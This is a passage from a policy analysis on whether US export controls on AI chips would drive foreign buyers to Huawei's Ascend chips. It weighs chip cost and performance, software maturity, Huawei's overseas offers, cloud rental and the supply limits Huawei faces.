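Calculating speed matters most for training. When a finished model writes an answer, the chip reads the model's weights from memory over and over, so memory speed often limits how fast it can respond. The 950DT roughly matches the H100 on memory speed. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's much faster B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar, but the two chips tie on memory speed per dollar.

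The Brazilian university wanted 64 H100s, which would cost about $1.6 million. To get the same 8-bit calculating speed, it would need 128 of Huawei's 950DTs, costing about $2.6 million. If it only wanted to run finished models, about 64 might be enough, for $1.3 million. These prices are guesses, and Huawei's weaker software would waste more of the chips' capacity. Electricity also adds to the cost. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 older Ascend chips, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia systems.

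Few buyers in third countries plan to train a frontier model, but many want to run an existing one, perhaps a free Chinese open-weight model, for a ministry, a bank or a hospital. A Huawei chip is probably good enough for that, particularly if the alternative is a long wait.

### Does the software hold customers?

Developers program AI chips through layers of software, and code tuned for one company's chips needs work before it runs well on another's. At present this mostly benefits Nvidia, whose CUDA software has been the industry standard for years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable".

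Huawei's chip division says this barrier has fallen over the past 18 months because leading laboratories now depend less on CUDA, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The division has an obvious interest in saying so, but some evidence supports the claim. DeepSeek has released tools that should make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use, and Huawei built the 950 to handle code written in CUDA's style.

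If software matters less, that strengthens the third step of the objection but weakens the fourth, because a customer who can easily leave Nvidia can later leave Huawei almost as easily. The objection is strongest for first-time buyers, such as a government building its first AI data centre. It has no CUDA code to rewrite, and once it has trained its staff on Huawei's system and signed a maintenance contract, it will have some reason to stay with Huawei.

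### What became of the offers abroad

Huawei's known offers have been small, and most have come to nothing.

| When | Where | What Huawei offered or considered | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Malaysia | Ascend chips for a national AI project, reportedly 3,000 | A deputy minister's office retracted her announcement, and Huawei said it had sold none there |
| July 2025 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Thailand | A few thousand older 910B chips | No final deals at the time |
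| June 2026 | Latin America | Ascend chips in Huawei's own cloud services | Under study, with no timetable |
| September 2026 | Malaysia and Egypt, among others | Exploring the markets | No known sales |

In 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the UAE showed little interest in Huawei's offer, while the Saudi data and AI authority seemed more receptive, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The Gulf states did not take the offer, even while they waited for BIS to approve the chips President Trump had promised them in May. But they had good reason to expect far more chips, and better ones, before long, so their choice is weak evidence of what a buyer without that prospect would do.

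American pressure also deters buyers. The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia* describes a Commerce Department warning about using Ascend chips anywhere in the world. The department reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence, so a company that used them could be breaking US law. A Saudi state-backed AI fund has said it would give up Chinese technology if Washington asked. Such pressure may keep Huawei out of some data centres, but it also confirms the complaint that Washington wants to control other countries' purchases of Chinese technology as well as American technology.

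By September 2026 the bigger obstacle was supply. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put aside its plans to sell AI chips worldwide. ServerNews quotes Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, as saying that the company could not meet demand even in China and had no plans to expand abroad for now, although it was supplying a limited number of foreign customers.

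### Renting Chinese chips

Huawei can win foreign users without exporting chips. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Huawei's cloud division began selling foreign customers access to clusters of Ascend 950 chips on 30 November 2026. Chinese customers had been able to rent them for only two months. Huawei was holding back hardware sales that same autumn.

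Renting out chips requires far fewer of them than selling them, because customers can take turns. In theory, 1,000 chips supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year. A start-up that uses eight chips for 500 hours needs 4,000 chip-hours, so 1,000 chips could serve more than 2,000 start-ups a year. They would all learn Huawei's software without needing a data centre, an import permit or a large loan. Huawei already tried this on a small scale in 2025, according to CIO Tech Outlook, when it offered remote access to CloudMatrix 384 because it could not spare the systems for export.

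The service suits small customers better than large ones, because a government that uses 10,000 chips all day takes them away from Chinese users just as it would if Huawei had exported them. Banks and hospitals may also hesitate to send personal data to a Chinese provider, especially if the servers are in China. Huawei is considering using the chips in its Latin American cloud services, but the head of that business said the 950 was "still in the early stages" in China (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

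Under the November 2026 rule, a Chinese cloud company in Malaysia can no longer count on large numbers of Nvidia chips to attract local customers, so its service gets worse and American rivals gain. But the rule also gives that company a stronger reason to bring in Ascend chips once it can get them.

### Would exports weaken China's own AI?

Supporters of the controls reply that while Chinese chips are scarce, every chip that goes to Malaysia is one that DeepSeek cannot have. If Huawei shipped 100,000 950DTs abroad, China would give up about 50,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly 6 per cent of Huawei's output for 2026. American officials who want to limit China's computing power should therefore welcome such exports.

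The reply is sound but incomplete. Huawei can export older chips that its best Chinese customers no longer want, as it tried to do in 2025. China can also still use chips in a Malaysian data centre if a Chinese company rents them.

Scarcity may also ease. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that Huawei plans to launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei says each generation will double the computing power of the last. The supply of Chinese memory will grow too, though at first it will mainly replace the foreign stockpile. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. That forecast is probably too low, because it leaves out smuggled memory and the slower memory used in half of this year's chips. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18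 million.

Epoch AI compares these figures with Nvidia's output, which it expects to approach 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and concludes that Huawei will remain far behind. That is the right comparison for judging who leads in AI, but it is less useful for judging whether Huawei can supply third countries, because Nvidia's total output doesn't matter to a buyer who wants 5,000 chips. If Huawei made 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030 and exported a tenth of them, those 1.2 million would be 24 times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a single country.

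For the objection to hold, Huawei would need chips to spare after filling its Chinese orders, and developers abroad would have to get them working without a team of Huawei engineers. BIS would also have to turn away, or badly delay, buyers who are unwilling to rent from an American company. Falling Ascend prices in China would be an early sign that Huawei has chips to spare. Deliveries of tens of thousands of chips to foreign customers would be a much stronger sign, but offers so far have been in the low thousands.

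### What American companies stand to lose

As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a blocked sale to Malaysia costs it little, because the chip goes to a customer in Texas or Tokyo instead. Nvidia would start losing sales if supply caught up with demand. Local distributors and server makers with South-East Asian customers are worse off, since they can't redirect their business so easily.

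In July 2025, US officials disagreed about how to respond to Huawei's offers, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Some wanted to approve the Gulf deals quickly, before Huawei could sign up customers and later sell them larger quantities. Others thought Nvidia's dominance gave Washington the leverage to demand better security from foreign data centres. Both had a point, but that leverage is only useful while buyers have no good alternative, which is an argument for getting security commitments now rather than in 2030.

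### A narrow rule and a worldwide one

The objection is weak against the part of the November 2026 rule that covers large Chinese customers, because Beijing is already pushing them towards Chinese chips and they would get Huawei's Ascend chips before other buyers with or without the rule.

The argument that controls drive buyers to Chinese suppliers has more force in the five named countries. American cloud companies can keep bringing chips into them, so most local users will not need Huawei, but a public project that wants its own machine might. Brazil's national supercomputer may need thousands of chips, about the size of order Huawei was looking for in 2025. Losing that sale would barely affect Nvidia's revenue, but it would give Huawei a showcase in Latin America's largest economy. BIS could avoid this by deciding such applications quickly.

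A worldwide rule could leave many more buyers without chips, but at first Huawei could supply few of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves roughly 18 per cent for everyone else. If other countries get the same share of Nvidia's 2026 output, they will receive about 4 million H100-equivalents. A rule that blocked a quarter of that would leave a gap of 1 million, more than Huawei's entire production. Most of the blocked buyers would have to rent computing power, wait or go without.

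The danger of a worldwide rule is longer-term. It would give dozens of governments a reason to support other suppliers, and give Huawei a large market once it has chips to spare. The severity would depend on how many buyers BIS refused as well as how many countries the rule covered. The Diffusion Rule applied almost everywhere but set high limits for vetted companies, so a well-run version might have driven away fewer customers than a five-country rule with year-long waits.
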